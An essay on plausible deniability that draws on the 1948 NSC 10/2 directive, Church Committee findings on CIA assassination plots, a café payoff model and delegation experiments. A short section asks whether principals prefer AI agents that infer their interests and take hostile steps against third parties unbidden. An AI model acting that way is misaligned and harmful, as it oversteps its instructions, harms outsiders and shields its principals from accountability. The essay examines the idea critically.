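# Plausible deniability and agents that escalate without being asked: covert action, firms and AI agents

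## What plausible deniability is and what an unordered hostile act is

Plausible deniability is a principal's ability to deny responsibility for an act because the available evidence does not tie him to it. The principal is the person, firm or state on whose behalf an agent acts. The agent may be an employee, a foreign militia or, more recently, an AI system. The term came from American intelligence work in the early Cold War, where it described a way of planning secret operations. People now use it for almost any situation in which someone in charge benefits from a subordinate's act and can say he never asked for it.

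Suppose a food van starts parking across the road from a café every day at noon, and the café's lunch trade drops. The owner tells his manager that he wants the lunch customers back by the end of the month, then goes away for a long weekend. She could print flyers or cut the price of the soup, but on Saturday night she slashes the van's tyres instead.

The owner is the principal and the manager is the agent. She concluded that he would be glad to see the van gone and would not ask many questions. That is an inferred interest, meaning what an agent concludes its principal wants, as opposed to what the principal has said. Slashing the tyres was an unbidden escalation, a hostile step against a third party that the agent takes without an order for that step. The owner had ordered her to win back customers, but that order would have covered the flyers just as well.

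When he comes home, he can truthfully say that he did not order the damage or know about it. He may also be telling the truth if he says he did not want it, but nobody else is in a good position to check.

### The directive of 1948

In December 1947 the National Security Council, where the US president settles foreign and military policy with senior officials, authorised the newly founded CIA to wage psychological warfare in peacetime. According to the State Department's official history, *U.S. Covert Actions and Counter-Insurgency Programs*, one reason for choosing the CIA was that it had funds it could spend without vouchers, which kept the risk of exposure in Washington low. Officials at the State and Defense Departments were dissatisfied with the CIA's early use of its new mandate, and on June 18, 1948 the council replaced the directive with a broader one, NSC 10/2.

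NSC 10/2 told the CIA to conduct "covert" operations, which it defined as activities the government conducts or sponsors against hostile foreign states or groups, or in support of friendly ones. The definition required the government to plan and carry out these activities so that its responsibility was not evident to unauthorised people, and so that it could "plausibly disclaim any responsibility" if they were uncovered. The permitted activities ranged from propaganda and economic warfare to sabotage, demolition and help for guerrillas. The definition excluded espionage and open fighting by recognised military forces. Excluding espionage makes some sense, because a good spy leaves nothing to notice. *Covert Action Reconsidered*, an article on the CIA's website, calls something covert if people can see its effects while its origin, sponsorship or purpose is deliberately hidden. For example,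 people can see that a warehouse has burnt down without knowing who ordered the fire.

Planners following NSC 10/2 therefore build deniability into an operation beforehand. The government has planned and paid for the operation and is responsible for it, so its denial is false, and the planners have to make it believable. A single document or talkative witness can destroy that denial. The café owner's denial is true as far as it goes. He didn't order the slashing, so no document will turn up to show that he did, although the van driver may still disbelieve him or may not care who gave which order.

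The false kind of plausible deniability worked badly, according to *Grey is the new black* (Cormac and Aldrich, 2018), which argues that the concept was flimsy even in its supposed heyday. American newspapers reported on the CIA's training of Cuban exiles before those exiles landed at the Bay of Pigs in 1961. When Britain ran a covert campaign against Egyptian interests in Yemen in the 1960s, President Nasser of Egypt sent the people in charge of it a Christmas card. Cormac and Aldrich propose separating two things that the American definitions combine, whether a government's involvement is visible and whether the government admits to it. British officials had already made roughly this distinction by 1964. They called an operation "untraceable" if nobody could prove the government's part in it, and merely "deniable" if there might be respectable evidence but ministers still thought it politically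 feasible to deny it in the House of Commons or at the United Nations.

Cormac and Aldrich acknowledge that operations that stayed secret cannot be studied, so the known cases probably make denial look weaker than it was. The British distinction is still useful because a denial that nobody believes can serve a purpose, such as giving an adversary an excuse not to retaliate.

People can also doubt a denial because of what they infer, even without direct evidence. Joseph and Malis (2025) observe in *Cover Stories* that researchers mostly treat deniability as a matter of avoiding direct evidence, and they shift attention to what an audience can infer. Everybody on the café's street knows who gains when the van disappears, so an owner with a clean paper trail has some deniability, but less than the paper trail alone would suggest.

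### Denial by the state and denial by the superior

NSC 10/2 protected the government as a whole. This is denial by the state, which means hiding from other countries that a government was behind an act. The president may know everything about the operation and have approved every detail, as long as foreigners cannot show that the United States did it.

Denial by the superior means keeping a leader ignorant of an act by his own side so that he can disclaim it. *Alleged Assassination Plots Involving Foreign Leaders* (1975), a report by the Senate committee under Frank Church, documents the shift toward this kind of denial. Its chapter *Covert Action as a Vehicle for Foreign Policy Implementation* explains that the doctrine was originally meant to keep covert acts from being attributed to the United States, and that officials later stretched it to mask the decisions of the president and his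 senior staff, which the committee thought absurd.

In its stretched form, the doctrine relied on ordinary office habits. Subordinates did not fully inform their superiors. An interagency committee that reviewed covert projects served as a "circuit breaker", so that the president did not have to consider them. People spoke in euphemisms, which let a senior official say later that nobody had told him. Euphemisms could also let a president convey a wish too indirectly for anyone to quote it.

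A government can fall back on denial by the superior when denial by the state fails. Gregory Treverton, an early scholar of covert action whom Cormac and Aldrich quote, described the aim as letting the government argue that it had not been involved or, failing that, that at least the president had not. Denial by the state has to hold against foreign intelligence services, journalists and captured fighters, any of whom may expose the sponsor. Denial by the superior can survive that exposure, and depends mostly on a few colleagues and their papers. But it has a drawback that denial by the state lacks, because a leader cannot supervise what he has arranged not to know. Congress later tried to prevent denial by the superior by requiring the president to report covert actions in a formal "finding", but it returned in the Iran-Contra affair of the 1980s.

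When an agent escalates without being asked, the superior can deny involvement fairly easily. He does not know about the act when it happens, so nobody has to withhold information from him or coach him.

### Four ways in which a hostile act can come about

The van's tyres could have ended up slashed after quite different conversations.

| How the act came about | What the owner had said | What he can truthfully say afterwards |
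|---|---|---|
| Secret order | Slash the tyres and keep my name out of it | Nothing that helps him; his denial is a lie |
| Hint | It would be a pity if something happened to that van | That he never told her to touch it |
| General instruction that the agent fills in | Get the lunch customers back | That he never told her to touch it and did not know she would |
| Act against the principal's wishes | Compete with the van, but leave it alone | That he had forbidden it |

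A general instruction is an order that names an aim but neither prescribes nor rules out particular means. Unlike an owner who hints, who is thinking of the tyres but avoids the word, an owner who gives a general instruction may never have thought about tyres.

Real cases don't fit the table neatly, because a listener can hear a hint where the speaker intended none, or miss one that the speaker did intend. The best-known hint in English history is Henry II's outburst about Thomas Becket, the archbishop whom his knights then murdered. In testimony reproduced in the Church Committee's *Findings and Conclusions*, a senator put the story to Richard Helms, a former director of the CIA. Helms agreed that a CIA director might take words like the king's as presidential authorisation.

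President Nixon's 1970 order on Chile was closer to a general instruction. He told the CIA to prevent Salvador Allende from taking office as president, and not to consult the committee that normally reviewed such projects. Mid-level CIA officers then had machine guns delivered to Chilean military men without asking even the officer who ran the programme. Chilean plotters encouraged by American officials tried to kidnap General René Schneider, and he died as a result. The Church Committee found that no American official had authorised or wanted his death, and it found no bad faith in the officers who sent the guns. It partly blamed the "blank check" that the CIA had received without being told which actions were permissible.

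The committee's nearest example of an act against the principal's wishes is the killing of Rafael Trujillo, the dictator of the Dominican Republic, in May 1961. American officials had supplied pistols and rifles to dissidents who meant to kill him. Washington then had second thoughts and asked its people there to have the dissidents "turn off" the attempt. The dissidents answered that the assassination was their own affair. It is debatable whether they were Washington's agents, since they had their own reasons for wanting Trujillo dead. The day before the killing, President Kennedy cabled that the United States could not condone assassination as a matter of general policy. In the same cable, he promised to recognise and support the dissidents' government if they succeeded.

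The committee had that cable and still could not settle what it meant. Kennedy may have opposed the killing, or he may have been preparing a record in case somebody later accused the United States of sharing responsibility. The committee allowed that both might be true.

An outsider sees a dead general or four flat tyres, an agent with some connection to a principal, and a principal who denies ordering the act. All four histories can produce that picture, and even investigators with access to documents and witnesses may be unable to tell which one is true. The Church Committee was sure that the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, had authorised a plot to kill Patrice Lumumba, the Congolese prime minister, though that plot played no part in his death. It left open whether Dulles was carrying out an order from President Eisenhower. One man who had attended a National Security Council meeting testified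 that he understood the president to have ordered the killing, but others from the meeting did not recall hearing such an order. Eisenhower may have given a secret order, or used strong language that Dulles took for one. Reviewing all the plots, the committee wrote that it could not tell whether the evidence was inconclusive because plausible denial had worked or because agencies had been able to act without express authority.

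One response is to assign responsibility without finding out whether anyone ordered the act. *Beyond Attribution* (Healey, 2012), a paper on cyber attacks, argues that for policymakers "who is to blame?" can matter more than "who did it?" It suggests holding nations responsible for major attacks that come from their territory or that their citizens carry out. Under such a rule, the café owner pays for the tyres whatever he said on Friday. This removes much of the value of a denial, but it treats an owner who forbade the slashing the same as one who ordered it.

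The argument about deniable escalation applies mainly to general instructions, because the agent chooses the hostile step and the principal can truthfully deny having ordered it. It also applies to hints, to the extent that the agent has to work out what the principal wants. A hint that both sides understand perfectly is a secret order. Secret orders and outright disobedience matter mainly because an outsider may mistake them for this kind of escalation.

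### AI agents and the claim under test

An AI agent is an AI system that receives a goal and tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and chooses its own steps towards the goal. At each step, a model takes in the instruction, any rules its operator has written and the results so far, and produces the next action. When the instruction and rules don't cover a situation, the action depends on what training has made likely, including learned patterns about what people who give such instructions usually want.

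Users normally give AI agents general instructions, because they would gain little from an agent if they had to spell out every step. This does not mean that agents will choose hostile steps when the instructions leave the details open, or that anyone would want them to.

The claim under test is that principals can disown hostile acts when their agents acted on what they inferred the principals' interests to be. The second part of the claim is that principals therefore prefer agents who commit such acts.

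The first part is about audiences, and it can fail. For example, a court may hold the principal liable regardless, or a rival may retaliate without waiting for proof. The second part is about motive, and it could be false even if the first were always true. The café owner might be able to disown the slashed tyres completely and still wish that his manager had printed flyers instead, because he now has an angry van driver across the road and a manager who carries a knife.

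The Church Committee warned that policymakers might deliberately use loose general instructions to evade responsibility for embarrassing activities. It also warned that subordinates given such instructions may take steps the policymakers would have refused if asked. The order and the denial can be identical in both cases, so a successful denial is poor evidence of what the principal wanted.

Better evidence comes from the principal's conduct before and after the act: whom he picked for the job, what he avoided asking, and how he treated the agent once he knew. If an owner gives the manager a raise afterwards, that suggests he approved of what she did. If he sacks her and pays for new tyres, he probably disapproved, although he might only be trying to make his denial more believable.

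## Why a principal may gain from not being asked: a simple model and laboratory tests

The café owner who would be glad to see the food van gone can order his manager to damage it, forbid her to, or tell her to win the customers back and let her decide how. A small payoff model shows when the third option serves him best. The model and its numbers are invented for illustration.

The owner gains B if the van disappears. If other people hold him responsible, he loses L, whether through a court, his customers or the van driver. They hold him responsible with probability p if he ordered the act and q if he did not. A manager who has to guess what he wants may go too far, for example by burning the van when slashing its tyres would have been enough. She does so with probability e, and he then loses a further D.

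On average, ordering the act is worth B − pL to the owner, and leaving it to her is worth B − qL − eD. B appears in both, so leaving it to her beats ordering when

(p − q)L > eD

The left side is the blame he avoids by not giving the order, and the right side is the loss her misjudgements cause him. The table uses B = 10, L = 40, p = 0.5, e = 0.1 and D = 15.

| What the owner does | Calculation | Average result |
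|---|---|---|
| Orders the act | 10 − 0.5 × 40 | −10 |
| Leaves it to her, with q = 0.2 | 10 − 0.2 × 40 − 0.1 × 15 | +0.5 |
| Leaves it to her, with q = 0.5 | 10 − 0.5 × 40 − 0.1 × 15 | −11.5 |
| Forbids it | nothing happens | 0 |

An owner who could get rid of the van only by giving an order would leave it alone, because he would lose 10 by giving it. When q is 0.2, he gains slightly by leaving it to her, so the act happens only because he can disown it. If q rises to 0.5, he gets as much blame as if he had given the order, and he also bears the losses from her mistakes. A law can raise q directly, as California's ban on the defence that an AI acted on its own is meant to do.

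The inequality compares leaving the decision to her only with ordering the act, but the owner can also forbid it. With these numbers, leaving the decision to her is better than ordering the act if q is below about 0.46, but better than forbidding it only if q is below about 0.21. Between those values, a calculating owner would tell her to keep away from the van. He also has to estimate q quite accurately, because at 0.22 he would already do better to forbid the act.

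The model assumes that the manager will certainly do something to the van. If she prints flyers instead half the time, the owner's gain falls from +0.5 to +0.25. The model also considers only whether the owner would gain, and an owner who would gain may still find the idea repellent.

### Finding the right agent without saying anything

The owner gains only if the manager guesses well, she takes the blame afterwards, and nobody can see how he chose, pressed or rewarded her.

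A manager who has worked for a principal for years and shares his dislikes will probably guess correctly what he wants. Getting her to take the blame is harder, because she can reduce her own punishment by saying that he wanted it. She may keep quiet out of loyalty, or because she was going to leave town anyway. *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher, 2012) describes a legal trade in agents who take the blame and leave. Firms in financial trouble hire interim executives who make the unpopular decisions and then move on. One supplier, the McShane Group, advertised that the permanent leadership could then take over "untainted by any residual negative feelings" towards their predecessor. The advertisement is evidence only of what the supplier thought its clients would pay for.

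An owner can also end up with agents who escalate without being asked, even if he never looked for them. Suppose he has ten cafés, each losing lunch trade to a food van parked outside, and promises a bonus to every manager who wins that trade back by the end of the month. Flyers help a little, but not enough to reach the target. Two managers slash the vans' tyres and reach it. He pays them their bonuses, promotes them and replaces the three managers whose figures are worst. When one manager asks what she is allowed to do, he tells her that he pays her to work that out, and the others stop asking.

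After a few rounds of promotions, more of his managers are people who damage vans, and the rest have seen who gets promoted. He has never hinted that he wants this, and he may not even know about it. An owner who rewards good figures would end up with the same staff even if he would be horrified to learn about the tyres. It counts against him if he had good reason to suspect something and deliberately avoided finding out. Lawyers call it wilful blindness when someone deliberately avoids knowledge of a fact he believes is likely, and courts may treat it as knowing.

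### Why people hint

An owner who doubts that his manager will guess correctly can drop a hint. *The logic of indirect speech* (Pinker, Nowak and Lee, 2008) explains hints with the example of a driver stopped for running a red light. The driver would like to bribe the police officer but does not know whether the officer is corrupt. If he says nothing, he gets a ticket. If he offers $50 outright, a corrupt officer lets him go and an honest one arrests him. If he only suggests that it might be best to take care of it here, a corrupt officer still lets him go. An honest officer may understand the hint but just writes the ticket, because he doubts that a bribery charge would stick.

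Suppose the ticket costs $200, an arrest is as bad as losing $2,000, and half of all officers are honest. (Only the $50 bribe comes from the paper.) Silence then costs the driver $200, an open offer costs him an average of $1,025, and the hint costs him an average of $125.

A hint helps the driver because honest and corrupt officers react to it differently. Pinker and colleagues show that if both kinds became more likely to act at the same steady rate as the remark became more direct, hinting would never be the driver's best choice. He should then either keep quiet or make the offer openly, depending on how many officers are honest. With the figures above, an open offer would make sense only if fewer than about 8 percent of officers were honest. Pinker and colleagues argue that an honest officer hesitates because innocent drivers sometimes say the same things, and a false arrest could get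 him into trouble.

A café owner who tells a manager it would be a pity if something happened to that van is in the same position as the driver. A willing manager will understand the hint, while a scrupulous one will have little to report to the police. In *Rationales for Indirect Speech*, Lee and Pinker call this the theory of the strategic speaker, who wants deniability because he is unsure whether his listener is cooperative or antagonistic.

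People also hint when they face no penalty. Pinker and colleagues mention a restaurant critic whose assignment was to bribe his way to a table. He was so anxious about being refused that he said things like "I was wondering if you might have a cancellation." They attribute this to the awkwardness of treating someone as if the relationship were of a different kind than he thinks it is. They add that people hint even when both sides understand, because plain words create common knowledge, in which each side knows that the other knows. An owner and a manager who have only hinted can both keep treating the tyres as her own idea.

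*The Logic of Indirect Speech Part One* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2013) notes that the 2008 paper is almost entirely theoretical, though a later experiment by Pinker and Lee found some support for it.

In the payoff model, a hint lowers e because the manager has less to guess, but it raises q because she can repeat it to a judge. With the numbers above, even a hint that removed all risk of overstepping would save the owner only 1.5, and he would lose that if the hint raised q by about four percentage points. An owner whose agent guesses fairly well is therefore better off saying nothing.

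### Avoiding knowledge and hiring someone else

So far L has stood for blame from other people, but people also blame themselves. Laboratory experiments suggest that many will avoid self-blame too if there is an easy way to do so.

Kuang, Dana and Weber, in *Exploiting Moral Wiggle Room* (2007), used a simple dictator game, in which one participant divides money and the recipient has no say. Participants could take $6 and leave the recipient $1, or split the money evenly at $5 each. Most chose the even split, according to Marginal Revolution's *Moral Wiggle Room* (2006). In another version, two people chose for the same recipient, and the selfish split took effect only if both picked it. Each was much more likely to pick it than someone choosing alone.

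The researchers also let participants choose whether to click a button to find out how their choice would affect the other person. Participants chose to stay ignorant, and fair behaviour declined. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed this in a double-blind experiment that also controlled for other explanations. The experimenters could not tell who had made which choice, so the participants were probably not just trying to look good in front of them. *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room* adds that people find it much easier to keep biased beliefs when all their peers share them. If that is right, an owner benefits when nobody in the office asks how the lunch trade recovered.

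In three experiments in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, 2010), principals repeatedly either decided how much money to share with a recipient or hired agents to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, often close to nothing. Bartling and Fischbacher summarise the explanation as diffusion of responsibility, in which the principal feels less responsible and the agent feels that he is only carrying out orders. By the same mechanism, the van's tyres could be slashed even if neither the owner nor the manager would have slashed them alone.

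### How much of the blame moves to the agent

These experiments are about what people do when they feel less responsible. Estimating the gap between p and q requires an audience that can punish.

Bartling and Fischbacher put students in Zurich into groups of four, each with a principal, an agent and two recipients. The principal could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for each person, or unfairly, with 9 each for himself and the agent and 1 for each recipient. Or he could let the agent choose between the two splits. The computer then picked one recipient, who could give up a point to take up to seven away from the others. Recipients had to say in advance how they would punish in each possible case.

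The table gives the average number of points that recipients took after an unfair split. The last two rows come from variants of the main experiment.

| How the unfair split came about | Taken from the principal | Taken from the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The principal chose it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The principal let the agent choose, and the agent chose it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The principal had to be fair or delegate, and the agent chose it | 1.53 | 2.85 |
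| The principal let a die decide | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Delegating to a person reduced the principal's punishment by about 69 percent. Letting a die decide reduced it much less. An audience might treat an AI agent more like a die than like a person, so delegating to an AI agent may protect the principal less than delegating to a person does.

The principals seem to have anticipated this. Only 17 percent of them delegated when nobody could punish, compared with 56 percent when recipients could. Under threat of punishment, delegating was also the most profitable choice, with an expected 5.93 points against 4.80 for the fair split and 4.73 for the unfair one. When Bartling and Fischbacher had other students play ten rounds, recipients did not blame principals more as they gained experience, and delegation rose from 53 percent of decisions in the first five rounds to 66 percent in the last five.

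This is fairly strong evidence that avoiding punishment is a motive for handing over a decision. It is weaker evidence that the principals wanted the unfair split, because 60 percent of the agents who got to choose in the main experiment picked the fair one, and some principals may have hoped for that.

Bartling and Fischbacher also propose a measure of responsibility that shows why the owner's choice of manager has to stay hidden. It divides responsibility in proportion to how much each person's move raised the probability of the bad outcome. On its own, this measure accounted for 42 percent of the variation in punishment, compared with 21 percent for a measure based on the outcome and 29 percent for one based on the players' intentions.

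Suppose the people on the café's street think that one manager in ten would slash a rival's tyres. If the owner seems to have left the matter to an ordinary manager, his decision leaves the probability at 10 percent. She then raises it to 100 percent by slashing the tyres, so all the responsibility is hers. Now suppose they learn that he hired her because she had done the same thing in her last job, and so put the probability at 80 percent once he leaves the matter to her. He has raised it by 70 points, and she raises it by the remaining 20. Although he has still never mentioned tyres, his share of the responsibility is 70 out of 90, or 78 percent.

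Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, found a smaller shift in blame. A principal could split $10 with a recipient, or sell the right to split it to an intermediary who had no say in the sale. An onlooker could then reduce the principal's earnings. Market Designer's *Moral judgments about economic transactions* (2010) compares the principal's choice to a university's choice between hiring janitors at a low wage itself and contracting with a company that employs them.

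Principals who kept the whole $10 lost an average of $5.22. Those who sold the right for $10, which also left the recipient with nothing, lost $4.30, or 18 percent less. In Coffman's averages, principals who made $7 or less lost about the same whether they kept the money or sold the right.

In some sales, the intermediary's choice was closer to acting without being asked. When a principal sold for $5, the intermediary could pass the other $5 on to the recipient or keep it. Onlookers took $0.78 from the principal if she passed it on and $1.27 if she kept it, so her greed, which he had made possible but not ordered, cost him only $0.49. However, he gained nothing from her greed, whereas the café owner gains from the slashed tyres.

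A hostile act usually takes something away from somebody, which may bother people more than a refusal to share. In Coffman's Taking Game variant, using a third party did not reliably reduce punishment. He then tested a version in which the intermediary could be made to take the money from the recipient and give it to the principal. Onlookers took $6.38 from a principal who got $10 this way and $7.67 from one who had kept the $10 himself. This version had only 24 participants, and the difference disappeared when the amount was $8 or less.

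Both results can go into the payoff model if one loosely treats the size of a punishment as the chance that others hold the principal responsible. Bartling and Fischbacher's principals still received 31 percent of their punishment when they delegated. With p at 0.5, that makes q about 0.153, and leaving it to the manager is worth about +2.4. Coffman's principals still received 82 percent when they sold for $10, which makes q about 0.412 and the value of leaving it to the manager about −8. One possible reason for the difference is that Bartling and Fischbacher's agents had a real choice, while a principal who sold for $10 had already settled what the recipient would get.

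That cannot be the whole explanation. Oexl and Grossman (2013), in *Shifting the blame to a powerless intermediary*, extended the Zurich experiment to agents who could choose only between two unfair splits. Principals who delegated to such an agent still received less punishment and earned more than those who chose selfishly themselves. Recipients also punished the agent more than when the principal chose directly, although the agent could not have chosen a fair split.

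In Garofalo and Rott's experiment, reported in *Shifting blame*, either the decision maker or a spokesperson told the recipients about the split. When there was room to shift blame, recipients punished both the decision maker and the spokesperson more often and more heavily for an unfair split if the spokesperson announced it. Garofalo and Rott attribute this to how the spokespersons delivered the news. This does not contradict the delegation results, because the spokesperson had not decided anything, but it suggests that an owner who sends someone else to explain the tyres could make things worse.

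### Small stakes and grave acts

The stakes in these experiments were small. A point in the main Zurich experiment was worth three Swiss francs, about $2.40 at the time, so the unfair split earned the principal less than $10 extra. Coffman's participants were dividing $10. Perhaps people punish a delegating principal lightly when they lose a few dollars because of him, but would not if they lost a business or a relative.

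The payoff model does not show whether a principal gains more from delegating more serious acts. If delegation removed the same share of the blame however serious the act, the principal's gain would grow with L. But people have more reason to investigate a serious act, and what they find may raise q towards p.

The Zurich experiment also made it easier for principals to avoid blame than it would be in an office. The researchers assigned roles at random and kept everyone anonymous, so a principal could not pick a ruthless agent, threaten him or promise him a promotion, and recipients had no such conduct to discover. An actual superior usually chooses his subordinates and knows them well, and other people know that he does.

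In the Zurich experiment, however, recipients knew that the principal had handed the decision over, and most of the points they took away were still the agent's. A superior who delegates and also conceals his part might do better than those principals.

The experiments make it plausible that an audience will often blame whoever acted last. They are a poor guide to how much blame shifts, since the reduction in blame was 18 percent in one game and 69 percent in another with similar stakes. They also provide very little evidence about what happens after a killing. In the Schneider case, the Church Committee looked beyond the officers who had sent the guns.

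## The CIA plots against Fidel Castro, 1960 to 1965

CIA officers spent about five years trying to have Fidel Castro killed, and investigators never established whether a president had told them to. In its 1975 report, the Church Committee found concrete evidence of at least eight plots. Unlike the laboratory experiments, these plots were meant to kill someone, and many of the participants later testified under oath about what they thought their superiors wanted.

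| Period | Plan | What came of it |
|---|---|---|
| July 1960 | A Cuban volunteer would arrange an "accident" for Castro's brother Raúl, for $10,000 | Headquarters cancelled the plan too late to stop him, but he found no opportunity |
| August 1960 to February 1961 | Cigars poisoned with botulinum toxin | An unidentified person took delivery of them; no known attempt to pass them to Castro |
| August 1960 to April 1961 | Gangsters would find a Cuban to slip Castro poison pills | A Cuban received the pills and later returned them |
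| April 1962 to February 1963 | Some of the same contacts tried again with new pills | The pills reportedly reached Cuba, but the officer in charge gave up |
| Early 1963 | An exploding seashell and a contaminated diving suit | Neither got past the laboratory |
| 1963 to 1965 | Help for a senior Cuban official who wanted to kill Castro | He received weapons, but the CIA broke off contact for security reasons |

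CIA security officials reached the gangsters through Robert Maheu, a private investigator the agency already used for jobs in which it did not want a government employee to get caught. Maheu approached the mobster John Rosselli, who brought in Sam Giancana and Santos Trafficante. The price for Castro's death was probably $150,000, and the cover story was that businessmen with interests in Cuba were paying. At this stage, the arrangement was meant to let the US government deny responsibility, as NSC 10/2 had prescribed in 1948.

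### What presidents and their advisers asked for

In May 1961, a few weeks after the Bay of Pigs invasion failed, the National Security Council agreed that American policy should aim at Castro's downfall (National Security Archive, 2019). This was a general instruction, since propaganda and sabotage might bring down a government as well as assassination.

The CIA was under intense pressure to act against Castro. Richard Bissell, who ran the agency's covert operations until February 1962, told the Church Committee that he had been ordered to "get off your ass about Cuba". Another CIA official said President Kennedy and his brother Robert, the attorney general, had berated Bissell in the Cabinet Room for doing nothing to get rid of Castro. Robert Kennedy later told the officials overseeing Cuban operations that "no time, money, effort--or manpower is to be spared".

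Senior officials also considered a good deal of violence and approved some of it. Under Operation Mongoose, a programme meant to start a revolt in Cuba, they discussed blowing up bridges and using chemicals to incapacitate sugar workers during the harvest. The committee thought CIA officers might understandably have concluded from this that violence was acceptable.

None of this amounts to an order to kill Castro. Kennedy administration officials told the Church Committee that the Cuban programme did not include assassination unless someone directly ordered it, and that they knew of no such order to Richard Helms, Bissell's successor.

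But they did not forbid it. At a meeting in August 1962, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara reportedly asked whether to explore assassinating Cuban leaders. General Edward Lansdale, who ran Mongoose, then told the CIA to prepare contingency plans for it. John McCone, the CIA's director, testified that he had objected immediately. William Harvey, who was running the second gangster plot, may not have known whether McCone objected to killing people or only to putting it in writing. McCone issued no general order against assassination.

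Robert Kennedy had a clearer opportunity to object in May 1962, when CIA officials told him about the plot that preceded the Bay of Pigs. They recalled that he was angry about not being consulted and seemed less troubled by the attempt itself. He demanded that they ask him before using gangsters again. The officials had an interest in showing that he had not minded, but the committee found no evidence that he told them to stop trying to kill people.

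### What the two directors knew

In December 1959, Allen Dulles, who directed the CIA until November 1961, approved a recommendation to give "thorough consideration" to Castro's "elimination". A month later, he told the Special Group, the interagency committee that reviewed covert projects, that the agency did not have a quick elimination in mind.

Bissell and Sheffield Edwards, the CIA's head of security, said they briefed Dulles on the gangster plot in the autumn of 1960. Edwards avoided what he called "bad words". He spoke of "an intelligence operation" and described a channel running from A to B to C. He recalled that Dulles merely nodded.

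Both men were certain that Dulles had understood. The CIA's inspector general, who reviewed the plots in 1967, thought a misunderstanding was unlikely. But the only person who had helped write that review and still worked at the CIA in 1975 told the Church Committee that avoiding plain words had made Dulles less likely to understand. Edwards also wrote in 1962 that the briefing came after the offer of money, so Dulles may have nodded at something his subordinates had already begun.

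In May 1961 Edwards told the FBI that Dulles knew nothing of his dealings with Maheu. Bissell thought Edwards said this to protect Dulles. If so, this was a case of denial by the superior. But if Edwards was telling the truth, the confident recollections of 1975 were wrong. The committee concluded that Dulles probably knew about and authorised the plots during his tenure.

The evidence about McCone, who succeeded Dulles as director, is clearer. He testified that he had known nothing about the plots and would have disapproved of them. Harvey said he and Helms had agreed not to brief McCone when they resumed the gangster plot in 1962. In August 1963 Helms gave McCone a memorandum from which McCone concluded that the earlier operation had involved assassination, but Helms let him think it had ended before he became director. McCone's denial was therefore probably true, and he does not seem to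 have arranged to be kept uninformed.

Harvey testified that he did not tell McCone in April 1962 because the operation was not far enough along, and did not tell him in August because he had by then decided to end it. Helms said the matter was sensitive and that he had never expected the plot to succeed. The Church Committee replied that several of Helms's reasons for keeping quiet were reasons to ask. A subordinate who thinks a plan is too sensitive to mention to his superior has probably guessed that the superior might say no.

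### What the officers took the words to mean

Helms testified that the administration had asked the CIA to get rid of Castro and that "there were no limitations put on the means". McCone, however, wrote in 1967 that expressions such as "dispose of Castro" and "knock off Castro" had always meant replacing the Cuban government. McCone had reason to prefer this harmless reading because a newspaper column had alleged CIA attempts on Castro's life, and Helms had just as much reason to remember a broad mandate.

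The inspector general thought people's words were an unreliable guide to what they meant. Some said "disposing of Castro" when they meant disposing of his regime, while others said "doing something about Castro" when they clearly meant killing him.

Harvey, who handled the poison pills, believed that every appropriate level in and beyond the CIA had fully authorised the plots, though he did not know who had given the authority or in what words. He relied on Bissell, who had told him it came from the highest level. Bissell was assuming that Dulles had told Presidents Eisenhower and Kennedy in a roundabout way. Dulles may never have told either president, and Helms testified that the doctrine of plausible denial forbade CIA officials to do so.

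Some of Helms's colleagues at the CIA had a different view of what counted as authorisation. Bissell testified that he had thought assassination required formal and explicit approval, and that he went ahead because he believed Dulles had given it. George McManus, Helms's assistant, faced similar pressure but said "it never occurred to me" that Robert Kennedy's vigorous words could authorise a killing.

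The committee suggested that their backgrounds might explain the difference. Helms had long experience of covert operations, whereas Bissell was a former academic and McManus had concentrated on intelligence and staff work. The committee warned against relying too heavily on this explanation, because two officials with no covert experience had understood remarks about Patrice Lumumba as urging or permitting his assassination.

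Helms's own later conduct is even better evidence that the words alone did not determine whether an officer took them as authority to kill. In 1970, when he was the CIA's director, President Nixon pressed him to keep Salvador Allende from taking office in Chile. Helms testified that the pressure was no weaker than it had been over Castro, yet he did not take it as authority to kill anyone. He had "already made up [his] mind" that the CIA would not do such things while he was director.

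What an agent infers from his superiors' words therefore depends partly on the agent. By his own account, Helms responded differently to similar pressure because his view of assassination had changed. This makes it harder to infer from the plots what Kennedy wanted. It also weakens Helms's suggestion that he was only doing what the administration had asked, since in 1970 he showed that he could set a limit himself.

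### Henry II and the Oval Office

Senator Charles Mathias put the story of Henry II and Thomas Becket to Helms. He pointed out that the king had only asked who would rid him of the archbishop, and had not told anyone to murder him. Helms agreed that the comparison held across the centuries.

Helms then added that he and his colleagues would have found it very difficult to discuss assassination with a president. He thought they all felt that they "were hired out to keep those things out of the oval office". An officer who believes that his job includes sparing the president the question will not treat the president's silence as a reason to stop, and he is unlikely to find out if he has misjudged what the president wants.

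The comparison leaves out the procedures that CIA officers could have used. From 1962, an enlarged Special Group that included Robert Kennedy oversaw Cuban operations and required plans in what one description called "nauseating detail". Harvey reported directly to the group and to Lansdale, but told neither about the gangsters. He said he would never raise something as sensitive as assassination in such a large gathering. The administration had set an open-ended aim, but it had not left the choice of methods entirely to the CIA.

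### Two explanations and a standard

The Church Committee found that someone of at least Bissell's rank had authorised the plots. It had too little evidence to conclude that Eisenhower, Kennedy or Johnson, their close advisers or the Special Group had authorised them. The committee wrote that the ambiguity of the system of command made it difficult to be certain at what levels people had known about or approved the plots.

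The Church Committee did not choose between its two explanations, a successful plausible denial and a failure of control. Either would leave vague minutes and officers who felt sure they had approval. Congress did not yet require a signed finding for covert action, so the lack of one does not show that the plots were unauthorized.

CIA officials also falsified and destroyed some records of the plots. Edwards and Harvey agreed to include false information in a memorandum that Edwards wrote about the gangster plot in 1962. Helms commissioned the inspector general's 1967 review and kept the finished report, but he had the working papers destroyed.

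Some of the officers' behaviour fits a failure of control slightly better. Bissell did not mention the plot to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, even when the two discussed developing a capability to assassinate. He and Dulles also left it out when they briefed the new president on covert action in Cuba. When CIA officials told Robert Kennedy about the earlier plot in May 1962, they let him believe it was over. It is odd that they misled the president's brother if the president had ordered the killing, though the president might have kept the order from him too.

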